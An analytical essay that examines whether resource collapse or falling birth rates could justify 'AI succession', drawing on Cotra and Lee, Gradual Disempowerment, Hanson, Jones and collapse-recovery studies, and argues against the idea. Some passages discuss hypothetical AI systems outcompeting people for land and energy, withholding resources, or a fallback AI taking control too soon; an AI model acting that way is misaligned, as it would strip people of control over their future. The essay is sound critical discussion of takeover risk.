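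*The Last Economy* (2025), by the AI entrepreneur Emad Mostaque, treats intelligence as a way to remove material limits. In a June 2026 essay on The Seneca Effect, Ugo Bardi objects that the book leaves out AI's need for energy, copper, lithium and cooling water. Bardi is criticising an optimist, but his point that an AI needs resources as people do counts equally against the claim that AI could survive a resource collapse that humanity could not.

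AI also needs constant repairs and new parts. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, last five to seven years. Some people think well-kept chips could last for decades, but even those would eventually need replacing. The factories that make chips depend on specialised suppliers in several countries and on engineers whose knowledge nobody has fully written down.

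In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published debate with Ajeya Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them going, and Lee agrees.

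### The capability dilemma

AI could survive a collapse only if machines could by then run the mines, power stations and chip factories without people. Otherwise, it would fail along with the industry that supports it. But machines that capable could also relieve much of the scarcity that was supposed to bring civilisation down.

Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes an earlier milestone called adequacy, when the machines in some part of the economy can produce at least some output without people, however slowly. No major sector has reached it. Even modern farms, with their excellent tractors and harvesters, would produce nothing if nobody worked on them.

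Machines that could do all this would be extremely useful to people. For example, they could help replace lost groundwater, one of the more serious limits. Estimates of how much the world's aquifers lose each year range from about 110 to 280 cubic kilometres. Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours, so replacing the loss would take roughly 400 to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. The low figure is similar to what data centres used in 2025, and the high figure to what they may use in 2030. Pumping the water to somewhere as high as western Kansas would about double the energy needed. This is far too expensive for most farmers today, but the cost would matter much less if robots could build the solar panels, the desalination plants and more robots.

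Cheap labour and energy would not fix every shortage. Robots can't bring back an extinct species or quickly refreeze an ice sheet. But the collapse argument depends on a failure that machines could survive but couldn't help people survive, which rules out most shortages of fuel, metal and water.

A defender of AI succession might argue that AI systems could survive a collapse on salvage. A small group of them could use the many processors and solar panels left behind for years while robots learned to make replacements. This is a fair objection to the idea that AI would stop almost at once. But human survivors could use the same panels and scrap metal, so the more useful the salvage is, the weaker the claim that people could never rebuild.

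AI might also survive with a small human workforce. Lee can imagine an AI running a society of people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots can replace them. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people because the work is so spread out. If a part depends on a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. In either case the AI would still need living people, so neither gives us a good reason to accept AI as humanity's successor.

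### Would a famine spare the machines?

The best reply to the dilemma is that a disaster could ruin harvests but spare machines, because AI needs no food, farmland or mild climate. But as long as people maintain the chips and power stations, a famine severe enough to destroy civilisation would stop the machines too. Climate disasters also harm machines directly, since heat makes cooling harder and drought reduces hydropower and the water that many other power stations need. Food shortages can lead to trade bans and war, and the IEA reports that data centres have already become targets in conflict zones.

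AI's survival would therefore depend on whether it became self-sufficient before the collapse, and the two debaters disagree widely about when that might happen. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036 and possible within five years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his middle estimate is 50 years. A collapse around 2030, as in the adjusted version of World3, would probably come too early for AI on either forecast. By 2050, AI would probably be self-sufficient on Cotra's forecast but probably not on Lee's.

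If Cotra is right and the machines are ready, they could make food without farms. Companies already grow edible protein from bacteria that feed on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. If such a process turned 15 per cent of the electricity it used into food energy, providing 8.3 billion people with 2,400 kilocalories a day would take about 56,000 terawatt-hours a year, twice the electricity the world used in 2025. Today's industry is far from that scale, and people can't live on protein alone. But nobody expects all farming to fail. Replacing the 170 kilocalories per person a day that might be lost to further warming under current policies would take about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 14 per cent of today's electricity use. An economy that could expand without human labour could probably supply that much.

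If harvests failed within a year or two, however, even very capable machines might not have time to build enough food factories, and AI could survive while billions of people starved. Only a sudden collapse like this fits the argument. Self-sufficient AI would already have to exist, the disaster would have to be too fast for that AI to counter, and too few people would have to survive to rebuild, even with the machines' help.

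### How close are robots to running industry alone?

Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) indicates how much automation already exists. Most of these robots do one job in one place, and people bring them parts and repair them. Running an economy without people would take machines that can deal with whatever goes wrong, which is one reason for the interest in humanoid robots.

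Manufacturers shipped about 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. But only 13 per cent went into manufacturing and 5 per cent into warehouses, according to 古月 (2026), in *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米*, an article on the Chinese business site Caijing. Together, that is about 4,000 robots. Most of the rest went to entertainment, education, research and the collection of training data. One manufacturer's robots produced 50 to 70 per cent as much per hour as a human worker.

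Reliability is a harder problem than speed. A robot that gets each action right 99 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of completing ten actions in a row. To have the same chance of completing 1,000, it would need to get each one right 99.99 per cent of the time. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the American company Figure tested its robots in 30 homes they hadn't seen before. Conditions vary more in homes than in factories, and Figure said the robots completed 56 per cent of trials of tasks such as folding towels and making beds. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 per cent, so better training can bring large gains quickly.

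Hands are a particular weakness. The Caijing article reports that advanced robot hands with a sense of touch last only a few weeks to three months in continuous industrial work. If factories build 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, they will have built about 100 million by the end of 2036. If each pair of hands lasts two months, those robots will need about 600 million new pairs a year. This is Lee's main reason for doubting that robots will replace people soon. He expects firms to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with simpler machines and keep a person for the rest.

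Cotra thinks that robots' minds limit them more than their bodies do, and AI is improving their minds quickly. The head of the Chinese robot maker Unitree expects the industry to solve its remaining problems with touch and contact within one to three years. Cotra also thinks that very advanced AI might bypass humanoid robots by designing microscopic machines that copy themselves, as bacteria do. Nobody has built such machines, but if AI can invent them, today's shortage of good robot hands would be weak evidence of when AI could do without people.

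### Data centres in space

Several companies want to put some AI hardware in orbit. SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million data-centre satellites and Blue Origin 51,600 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*). On 1 October 2026 Google launched a test satellite carrying four of its AI chips. Solar panels in orbit can avoid night and bad weather, and satellites need no farmland, river water or local planning permission.

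Orbital data centres are at an early stage. Google's satellite generates about one kilowatt, while a large AI campus on the ground draws a million times as much. In TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, Google's head of data-centre energy puts the cost of computing in space at up to 100 times the cost on Earth. Elon Musk said in January that space would be the cheapest place for AI within three years, but SpaceX has warned investors that its orbital data centres might never make money.

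Even cheap orbital data centres wouldn't help AI survive a collapse on Earth, because factories on the ground make their chips, solar panels and rockets. Satellites in low orbit gradually fall back into the atmosphere unless they have fuel to stay up, and at present nobody can easily visit one to replace a failed part. A data centre in orbit therefore needs everything that one on the ground needs, plus a working space industry. This would change only if machines could mine and manufacture in space, as Bardi assumes in forecasting that AIs will mostly leave the Earth. Such machines could also do a great deal for people on Earth.

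### What if the technology exists but nobody shares it?

Machines able to relieve human scarcity might not be used for that purpose, though the first half of the dilemma assumes they would be. The world already produces enough food for everyone, yet about 8 per cent of people go hungry. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI built in an economy devoted to growth could make a few people much richer while billions still lacked essentials.

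They also expect something like the Jevons paradox, with growth in use outweighing gains in efficiency. AI is an example. The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least nine-tenths a year, yet AI data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. If both figures applied to the same work, people would have run the equivalent of fifteen times as much AI as the year before.

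This reply shows that capable machines wouldn't automatically end poverty, but it doesn't rescue the collapse argument. The shortage it describes persists because someone is withholding the means to relieve it, not because resources have run out. If the machines' owners are withholding them, the obvious response is to change who owns or controls the machines. If the AI systems themselves are withholding them, people have a strong reason not to give those systems more control. A successionist could still say that such an AI would make better use of the resources, but that is the allocation premise, which needs a separate defence.

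### How succession could cause scarcity

AI could also create a shortage that didn't exist before. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people might lose control of the economy without any sudden takeover. The part of their argument that concerns resources runs roughly like this:

1. The economy serves people largely because it needs their work. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending about 70 per cent.
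2. If AI does most of the work, most income will stop going to workers, and people's share of spending will shrink.
3. AI systems, and the firms that run them, will then bid against people for land, energy and raw materials.
4. If AI can earn more from those inputs, their prices will rise until many people can't afford necessities, even though the economy as a whole is growing.

Suppose a family earns $40,000 a year and spends $15,000 of it on food, energy and housing. AI makes the economy five times as large, and government payments double the family's income to $80,000. But if competition for land and power raises the cost of those necessities sixfold, to $90,000, the family can no longer afford them, even though films, software and medical advice might be almost free and official figures would show a boom.

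Rising food prices did the same to poor families in Bangladesh in 1974. Kulveit and colleagues warn that firms might also stop maintaining the supply chains for human goods because serving AI would pay better.

On a small scale, AI is already competing with consumers for computer memory. AI orders now take up about half of the available capacity for the main kinds of memory chip, according to a forecast by the research firm IDC reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7 per cent in 2026 and another 16.5 per cent in 2027, to about 50 per cent above its 2025 level. Shipments of personal computers are likely to fall by 13.9 per cent in 2026 and 11.2 per cent in 2027, and *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that expensive memory is pushing cheap models off the market.

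Poorer buyers lose most. Manufacturers sold 533 million phones for under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects them to sell about 180 million in 2027. IDC expects shipments of Apple's phones, which are generally more expensive, to fall by only 2.8 per cent that year.

The memory shortage differs in two important ways from the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The buyers are companies that sell services mostly to people, not AI systems spending money for their own ends. And while the supply of land can barely grow, manufacturers can build more memory factories, which is why IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028.

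Competition for land is still a long way off, as Bardi's figures for deserts suggested. A hectare of solar panels in a sunny place generates about 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, so panels covering 9,500 square kilometres could supply all the electricity that data centres may use in 2030. That area equals 0.06 per cent of the world's cropland. If data centres' electricity use kept growing at the projected rate of about 14 per cent a year, their panels would need an area equal to a tenth of all cropland by the late 2060s. At 50 per cent a year, they would need that much by about 2043. Many of the failed forecasts went wrong by extending growth rates like this, so neither date is a prediction. But the calculation shows how quickly a tiny share could become a large one if self-sufficient machines removed the usual limits on growth.

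In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the biophysicist Stock (2026) argues that AI would have no reason to compete with people for the Earth, because humans need little compared with the energy available to an advanced civilisation and AI does best in the cold vacuum of space. But computers are hard to cool in a vacuum, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. Google runs the chips on its test satellite for about 15 minutes at a time and then lets them cool. Space offers far more energy than the Earth, so Stock may be right in the long run. Until computing there becomes cheaper, however, AI companies will mostly keep building where people live.

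Ownership could matter more than total supply. If ordinary people owned shares in land and machines, higher rents and profits would raise their incomes as well as their bills. Governments could also reserve land and energy for human needs. O'Neill and colleagues favour caps on total resource use, and the IEA notes that data centres needn't raise electricity prices where there is spare capacity and regulators allocate costs fairly. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

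Any such protection depends on people keeping enough power to enforce it. A society that handed resources and final control to AI because it feared a shortage would give up that power and could cause the shortage it was trying to avoid.

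## Is a shortage of people a stronger premise than a shortage of resources?

Some writers now fear a shortage of people rather than resources, whereas Malthus and Ehrlich feared that there would be too many people. The newer forecast is better grounded. Women in more than half of all countries have fewer than 2.1 children on average, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. That number is roughly the replacement level, which keeps a population steady without migration where few children die. But a shrinking population supports the case for AI succession only if it does lasting harm that AI can't prevent while people stay in charge.

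### Hanson's argument

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, sets out the worry in a blog post, *Bow To Our Future Overlords*. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. World population will soon fall fast. Large enough payments to parents would stop this, but voters won't support them.
2. The economy will shrink too, and with it the savings from producing on a large scale.
3. Innovation will fall even faster, partly because new ideas get harder to find and older populations produce fewer of them.
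4. Insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, will keep growing and eventually inherit the world.
5. Only AI as generally capable as people, or an end to ageing, could prevent this, and it would have to come in time.

Hanson thinks low fertility is a symptom of what he calls cultural drift. In an interview, Ivan's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says the world of 1700 had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures living close to starvation. A village with harmful customs soon failed, and its neighbours took over. Today there are perhaps ten distinct cultures at most, all rich enough to survive bad customs for generations. The economy also doubles in under 20 years instead of about 1,000, so customs go out of date much sooner. As a result, habits such as late parenthood can spread worldwide before anyone notices the damage.

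This is hard to test, and Hanson's counts of cultures are guesses. Falling birth rates also needn't be a mistake, since they are partly a result of more children surviving and schooling lasting longer.

His forecast about the Amish depends on their growth rate holding for centuries. He puts their number at 400,000 and says it doubles every 20 years. At that rate there would be about 410 million Amish in two centuries, so they would dominate only if the rest of the population had shrunk a great deal. If the rest of the population peaked at 9 billion in 2056 and then shrank by 1 per cent a year, the two groups would be equal in size around 2257, at about 1.2 billion each.

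One of Hanson's readers objects that hundreds of millions of Amish couldn't all live in small farming communities. Many would have to move to cities, where their birth rates would probably fall to the low level of their neighbours'. Ivan makes a related point, that people who leave strict groups keep replenishing the mainstream. Hanson accepts that this delays the mainstream's decline, but thinks people will stop leaving for the mainstream once it is too small to attract them.

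### Does Hanson recommend AI succession?

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". He says people are giving AIs human traits such as humour, friendship and a taste for art, which those AIs will tend to pass on to the AIs they build. He argues that fighting AI would be an evolutionary mistake because natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even very strange ones.

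*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson doesn't distinguish genes, which parents pass on to their children, from ideas, which can spread to anyone. A novelist's readers may absorb a great deal from her, but that gives her no reason to leave them the house her children would inherit. Hanson replies in effect that culture has long mattered more than DNA in human evolution. Even if he is right, natural selection has also favoured cruelty, so what it favours doesn't settle what people should do.

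Hanson expects AI to run the world eventually, and he broadly welcomes it. In Nielsen's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview whose title is much blunter than his answers, he compares the change to farmers replacing foragers and advises people to join the new world as best they can. But he says it would be "pretty bad" if AI killed off humans, and he wants people to keep their property. He argues that if AIs shared courts and markets with people, any AI that favoured robbing humans would have to wonder whether it might be robbed next. He is a successionist in the broad sense, but he doesn't want people to die out.

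However, he welcomes AI for evolutionary reasons, not because of low birth rates. The argument in the 2023 article would apply equally to a growing population. In 2025 he appeared in Dan Faggella's "Worthy Successor" series. According to Faggella's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that the present world order will probably collapse and give way to something more adaptive, which could as easily be an Amish civilisation as an artificial one.

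Hanson told Ivan that AI would solve the fertility problem more or less automatically, because more AIs are easy to make. But he thinks AIs would multiply until wages fell to subsistence level, and that they could drift culturally too, since they would learn their values from human culture. His preferred remedy is a new form of government that uses betting markets to choose policies, with an inspiring goal such as getting a million people to live in space. He also fears that population decline will delay advanced AI, because people have to build it, so on his view a shortage of people is more an obstacle to AI succession than an argument for it.

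### Why fewer people could mean fewer ideas

The claim about innovation has a more precise version. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A recipe for a vaccine works as well for a billion people as for a million. The more people there are to discover things, the faster everyone's living standards can rise:

growth rate of knowledge = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

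Here N is the number of people and A is the stock of knowledge, which determines income per person. The constant α sets the scale. The exponent λ is below 1 if people partly duplicate each other's discoveries, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as knowledge grows.

In the simplest case, λ is 1 and β is 0, so growth is proportional to population. Suppose income per person is growing by 1 per cent a year when the population starts to shrink by 1 per cent a year. After about 70 years, half the people are left and income grows by only half a per cent. Growth keeps fading, and income levels off at:

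final income = today's income × e^(g ÷ η)

where g is the starting growth rate and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. With both at 1 per cent, final income is 2.7 times today's. If the population shrank by only half a per cent a year, it would be 7.4 times.

In Jones's more realistic version, ideas become harder to find. With parameter values based on research into how much effort new advances take, income levels off at only 60 to 90 per cent above today's. The table shows both versions for a population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3 in the last column.

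| Years of decline | People left | Income if ideas stay as easy to find | Income if ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 61% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 14% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| No limit | Approaches 0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Jones assumes an endless decline in population to see what would follow, and his model predicts that living standards would stagnate at a higher level than today's. Because the decline is an assumption, the model doesn't predict extinction. He also stresses the difference between a shrinking population and a small one. A population that stopped shrinking, however small, would keep getting richer, though ever more slowly.

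In a second version, parents choose how many children to have, but they don't consider that a child's ideas may benefit everyone else, so they have fewer than would be best for society. A government could correct this and restore growth if it acted soon enough. If it waited too long, new ideas would be so few compared with existing knowledge that another child's ideas would bring almost no benefit to others, and even the best policy might leave the population shrinking.

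Jones is more optimistic than Hanson, who expects the economy and its technology to go backwards. But Jones's model leaves out ageing and the loss of knowledge, which has sometimes happened in small populations. Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years of isolation and that the people of tiny Flinders Island died out. Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole. The world had about a billion people in 1800, when the Industrial Revolution was already under way, so a population far smaller than today's could be large enough to make progress, though it might be too small to keep every modern industry going.

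### How far will population fall?

The United Nations' latest projections, *World Population Prospects 2024*, show world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. They put the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

Several forecasters expect world population to peak earlier and lower than the UN does. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) reports on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who put the peak in 2056 and think world fertility may have dropped below replacement for the first time in 2026. They found a downward trend in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any of them. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, suggests a similar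 peak. A 2020 projection in *The Lancet* by Stein Emil Vollset and colleagues falls between these and the UN's.

| Projection | Peak population | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| UN, 2004 | 9.2 billion | 2075 |
| UN, 2015 | No peak this century (11.2 billion in 2100) | – |
| UN, 2019 | No peak this century (10.9 billion in 2100) | – |
| Vollset and colleagues, 2020 | 9.7 billion | 2064 |
| UN, 2022 | 10.4 billion | 2086 |
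| UN, 2024 | 10.3 billion | 2084 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2026 | 8.9 billion | 2053 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | 9.0 billion | 2056 |

The National Research Council found that the UN's population projections for 2000 were very accurate, but projecting the population in 2100 is much harder. Most people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born, whereas a forecast for 2100 depends on how many children people not yet born will want. The UN raised its figure for 2100 by about 2 billion between 2004 and 2015, then cut it by 1 billion.

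Forecasts of depopulation have also failed. In 1935 the British statistician Enid Charles calculated that if birth rates kept falling, England and Wales could have fewer than 5 million people within a century. They now have over 60 million, thanks to a post-war baby boom, longer lives and immigration. Today's forecasts could still be right, because fertility has been below replacement for decades in many countries, and the fall is worldwide, so immigration can't make up for it everywhere.

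The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that we shouldn't expect the world's population to level off. At the time, no country where lifetime births had fallen below about 1.9 per woman had returned to replacement level. If women everywhere had 1.6 children on average, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the last. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, a population of 9 billion would have fallen to about 600 million, as many people as lived in 1700.

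Spears and Geruso think depopulation would be a great loss, because fewer people would live good lives and fewer would make discoveries. They also argue that it would come far too late to stop climate change, since emissions have to fall within decades. But they want people to stabilise the population by freely choosing larger families, and they don't propose AI as humanity's heir. There is also time to respond, because even the lowest projection in the table has more people alive in the 2050s than today.

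### Could birth rates recover?

Governments have had limited success in raising birth rates. Hungary spent heavily on tax breaks, loans and other help for parents, and fertility rose from about 1.2 births per woman in 2011 to 1.6 in 2021, but it was back to about 1.4 by 2024. Coercion has done terrible harm for little lasting gain. When Romania banned most abortions in 1966, fertility almost doubled within a year, then fell again as women found ways round the ban, including illegal abortions that killed thousands.

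Yet modern life doesn't always bring low fertility. Israel is rich and well educated, and women there have nearly three children on average. Religious families account for much of this high fertility, but secular Jewish women also have more children than women in most rich countries. American fertility rose from about 2.2 children per woman in the mid-1930s to 3.7 in 1957, although Hanson can fairly point out that the boom was temporary.

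Selection might raise birth rates where policy fails. If some families or communities consistently have more children, and those children do the same, they will make up a growing share of the population. Jones mentions this possibility, citing Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose fertility was above seven children per woman in recent decades. A 2022 paper by Samuel Arenberg and colleagues, including Spears and Geruso, explains that even if children take after their parents, the population will still shrink if the high-fertility group's own birth rate eventually drops below replacement. Most of the group's children also have to stay in it, as most Amish children have so far.

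### What if AI does the research?

AI could make new ideas depend less on population size. In a paper quoted in *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Jones points to two ways new ideas could keep coming: research could draw on talented people whom poverty and barriers to women have kept out, and AI could help or even replace human researchers.

AI is already doing work of this kind. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins. Determining just one in a laboratory could take years. By 2026 AI systems had also proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. People still chose most of the questions, and medicine and engineering need experiments as well as proofs. But this progress came decades before the population is expected to peak, so the shortage of innovators that Jones describes may never happen.

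Suppose people supply 100 units of research effort, falling by 1 per cent a year, while AI supplies 10 units, growing by 5 per cent a year. The total dips from 110 to about 107 after a decade or so, passes 110 again after 23 years and reaches 175 after 50. This assumes that the two kinds of effort are interchangeable. Faster thinking won't shorten a drug trial that patients have to spend ten years in, for example. But the shortage of ideas could disappear without AI owning anything or having the final say over anyone's life.

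A successionist could answer that AI researchers won't produce more children, so humanity might still die out and need a successor. But the decline would be very slow. If a population of 9 billion shrank by 1 per cent every year, about a billion people would remain after 220 years and about a million after 900. People would have many generations to change their minds about having children, and an irrevocable handover now would take that decision away from them.

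Hanson himself forecasts that the Amish or groups like them will refill the world, so humanity won't dwindle away. He fears that they would discard much of what he values, above all open intellectual inquiry. Someone who shared that fear might prefer AI heirs to Amish ones, but that preference would be about whose values should shape the future, not about a shortage of people.

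## If collapse were likely, would succession be the right response?

Even if a global collapse is likely, and AI systems will be able to run their own mines and factories before it comes, that doesn't show that people should accept AI as their successor. Humans might recover from the collapse, or have better ways to prepare for it.

This decision depends most on the chance of a collapse from which people never recover. If a collapse is 50 per cent likely, and the survivors' descendants then have a 20 per cent chance of never rebuilding, the chance of a permanent collapse is 10 per cent.

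### Would people recover?

A long collapse need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats how long a collapse lasts and whether people can recover from it as separate questions, because recovery may still be possible after centuries of decline. The city of Rome once had perhaps a million inhabitants, lost most of them as the western empire fell, and didn't pass its old peak until the 1930s.

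Prehistoric populations usually recovered much faster. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024), Riris, Silva and colleagues used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains to estimate how populations changed in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They found 154 downturns, periods when a population fell well below its long-run trend. Half lasted less than about a century, and only 29 lasted more than 500 years. Regions with frequent downturns withstood later ones better and recovered from them faster.

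However, recovery was often incomplete. In 86 per cent of cases, the population was still below its starting level when the downturn ended, though in 40 per cent it had regained at least nine-tenths of that level. Newcomers may also have helped repopulate some of these regions, but a worldwide collapse would leave no prosperous neighbours for them to come from.

Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that every past collapse was local, so other advanced societies could carry on. He still finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never recover from. His difficulty is weak evidence, since nobody has seen a global collapse, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who says recovery is impossible.

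Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that people starting again as hunter-gatherers would need about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to build complex states and 500 to industrialise, or roughly 5,000 in all. China industrialised faster, cutting the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years, but it could borrow technology from countries that were already industrial. Jehn thinks survivors would probably return to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years, but is unsure whether they would get any further.

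Luisa Rodriguez is more optimistic. In a draft from 2019 and 2020, she put the odds of recovering today's technology at 97 to 99.99 per cent. She guessed recovery would take between 100 and 33,000 years, then estimated the chance that a natural disaster would wipe people out first. At 1 in 870,000 a year, that chance is about 1 per cent over 10,000 years. But her calculation assumes people will rebuild if they survive long enough, which is the point in dispute.

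When Rodriguez later published the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She also thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had before, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for a very long time. People began farming in several places soon after the climate became warm and stable about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that survivors could farm again only if the climate allowed it.

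Both estimates assume a much deeper collapse than most resource forecasts predict. Even in World3's standard run, billions of people are still alive in 2100, and they would have farms, tools and schools to build on.

### Hoyle's single chance

The British astronomer Fred Hoyle gave the best-known argument that a collapse would be permanent. In a passage from *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), reproduced in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*, he called the rise to advanced technology "a one-shot affair". Hoyle thought that once the coal, oil and rich ores people had relied on were gone, no species could make that rise again, however competent. He was writing about intelligent life on any planet and wasn't recommending that machines succeed us, but a successionist could use his argument to claim that people should build AI successors while they still can.

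Hoyle was least convincing about metals. Much of the copper already mined is in cables, pipes and scrapyards. It is far purer than any ore, and survivors could melt it down without mining.

Fuel is a bigger problem, though plenty of coal is still within reach. Rodriguez points to the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what Britain mined in 1850. Survivors couldn't match that output without the mine's enormous machines, but they could reach coal there without digging deep shafts.

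They could also make charcoal, which burns hotter than coal and comes from wood that can be regrown. But growing the wood takes a lot of land. If a hectare of managed woodland yields 5 tonnes of dry wood a year, and a tonne of wood holds two-thirds as much energy as a tonne of coal, replacing the coal Britain mined in 1850 would take about 15 million hectares. That is roughly two-thirds of the island, before counting the energy lost in turning wood into charcoal.

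The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell, who supervised Rodriguez's research, has asked whether people could build an industrial society without fossil fuels. Long Now's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes his answer: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." He suggests burning wood for heat and using renewables for electricity, which would work only for a fairly small population.

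Survivors would have one large advantage over the people who first industrialised, because they would know what was possible. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide. Some 80,000 of them are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries. But books don't contain everything. The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore himself, and it worked for only thirty seconds. Europeans also forgot how to make Roman concrete for well over a thousand years, although Roman buildings still stood around them.

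Hoyle's argument therefore gives good reason to expect a slow and difficult recovery, but not to rule one out. It also fits some collapses less well, because Hoyle assumed that the coal and oil would be gone, and a collapse caused by failed harvests could leave a lot of coal in the ground. Repeated collapses would be more worrying. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or perhaps a few times, but is much less sure about many times.

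### What else could people do?

If people expect a collapse, they can use fewer resources. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible civilisations over 1,000 years. Each civilisation collapsed when its resources ran out or a random disaster struck, stayed dormant for a time, and then restarted with part of its original resources. How fast a civilisation used resources and what share it recovered after a collapse consistently had the largest effects on how long it was active.

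One of the ten starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It stays dormant for 100 years, restarts with 60 units, and uses those up in 24 years. Over the 1,000 years, it is active about 38 per cent of the time. Doubling the share of resources it recovers would raise this to about 48 per cent, and halving its yearly use would raise it to about 62 per cent.

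Blanco and colleagues chose most of these numbers to fit imagined societies rather than measuring them. They also assumed that recovery always follows collapse, so the simulation can't show whether a real collapse would be permanent. But it does show how conservation could both delay a collapse and leave more for the survivors. Leaving coal unburnt would do both, because it would limit climate change and save fuel for rebuilding.

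Voluntary family planning can also reduce resource use by shrinking the population, but only over generations. About 134 million babies are born each year and roughly 63 million people die, so even if births halved overnight, the population would still grow slightly.

People could also use AI as a tool to breed heat-tolerant crops, design cheaper batteries or find leaks in water systems, without giving AI systems any right to the future. The main risks are that its owners keep the benefits for themselves, or that people depend on AI so heavily that they lose control anyway.

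Finally, people could stay in control and prepare a fallback in case they fail. The simplest fallback, which requires no AI, is a collection of the knowledge that survivors would need. The Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, has started one called the *Manual for Civilization*. A more ambitious fallback would be an AI system that could teach survivors and help them rebuild. The system would need to become humanity's heir only if everyone died, and then it would displace nobody.

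Such a fallback would be risky because an AI system told to take charge after a permanent collapse might mistake a temporary collapse for a permanent one. In Rome in the year 700, for example, it could easily have given up on a city that would later grow larger than ever. If it took charge too soon, people might rebuild their towns and industry but never regain control of their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a recoverable collapse and a permanent loss of human power could occur together.

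| Response | How it helps | Main weakness | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Delays collapse and leaves more for rebuilding | People bear the costs now, and some may refuse | Yes |
| Smaller population | Lowers demand over generations | Too slow for the most urgent dangers | Yes, but slowly |
| AI as a tool | Makes food, water and clean energy cheaper | Owners may not share the benefits | Yes, while people keep control |
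| AI as a fallback | Helps survivors, or carries on if everyone dies | It could take charge too soon | Only if its safeguards work |
| Succession now | An AI future no longer depends on human civilisation surviving | People lose the future even if no collapse was coming | No |

### When would succession be the better bet?

A simple model, invented purely as an illustration, helps to show what a forecast of collapse can contribute. Let H be the value of a future that people control, and A the value of a good future that AI systems control. The chance of permanent human collapse is p. The chance that succession goes well if people choose it now is s, and the chance that a fallback goes well after a permanent collapse is t. The two choices are then worth:

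succession now = s × A

waiting = (1 − p) × H + p × t × A

Waiting therefore gives people a chance of keeping their own future, and some chance of a good AI future if they lose it.

Suppose first that the fallback is just as likely to go well as succession now, so t equals s. If humanity collapses for good, both choices lead to a good AI future with the same probability, so they differ only if humanity would have survived. Succession now is therefore better only if sA is greater than H, whatever the chance of collapse. For that to hold, an AI future must be worth so much more than a human one that people should take the gamble even if no collapse is coming, and this claim needs a separate defence.

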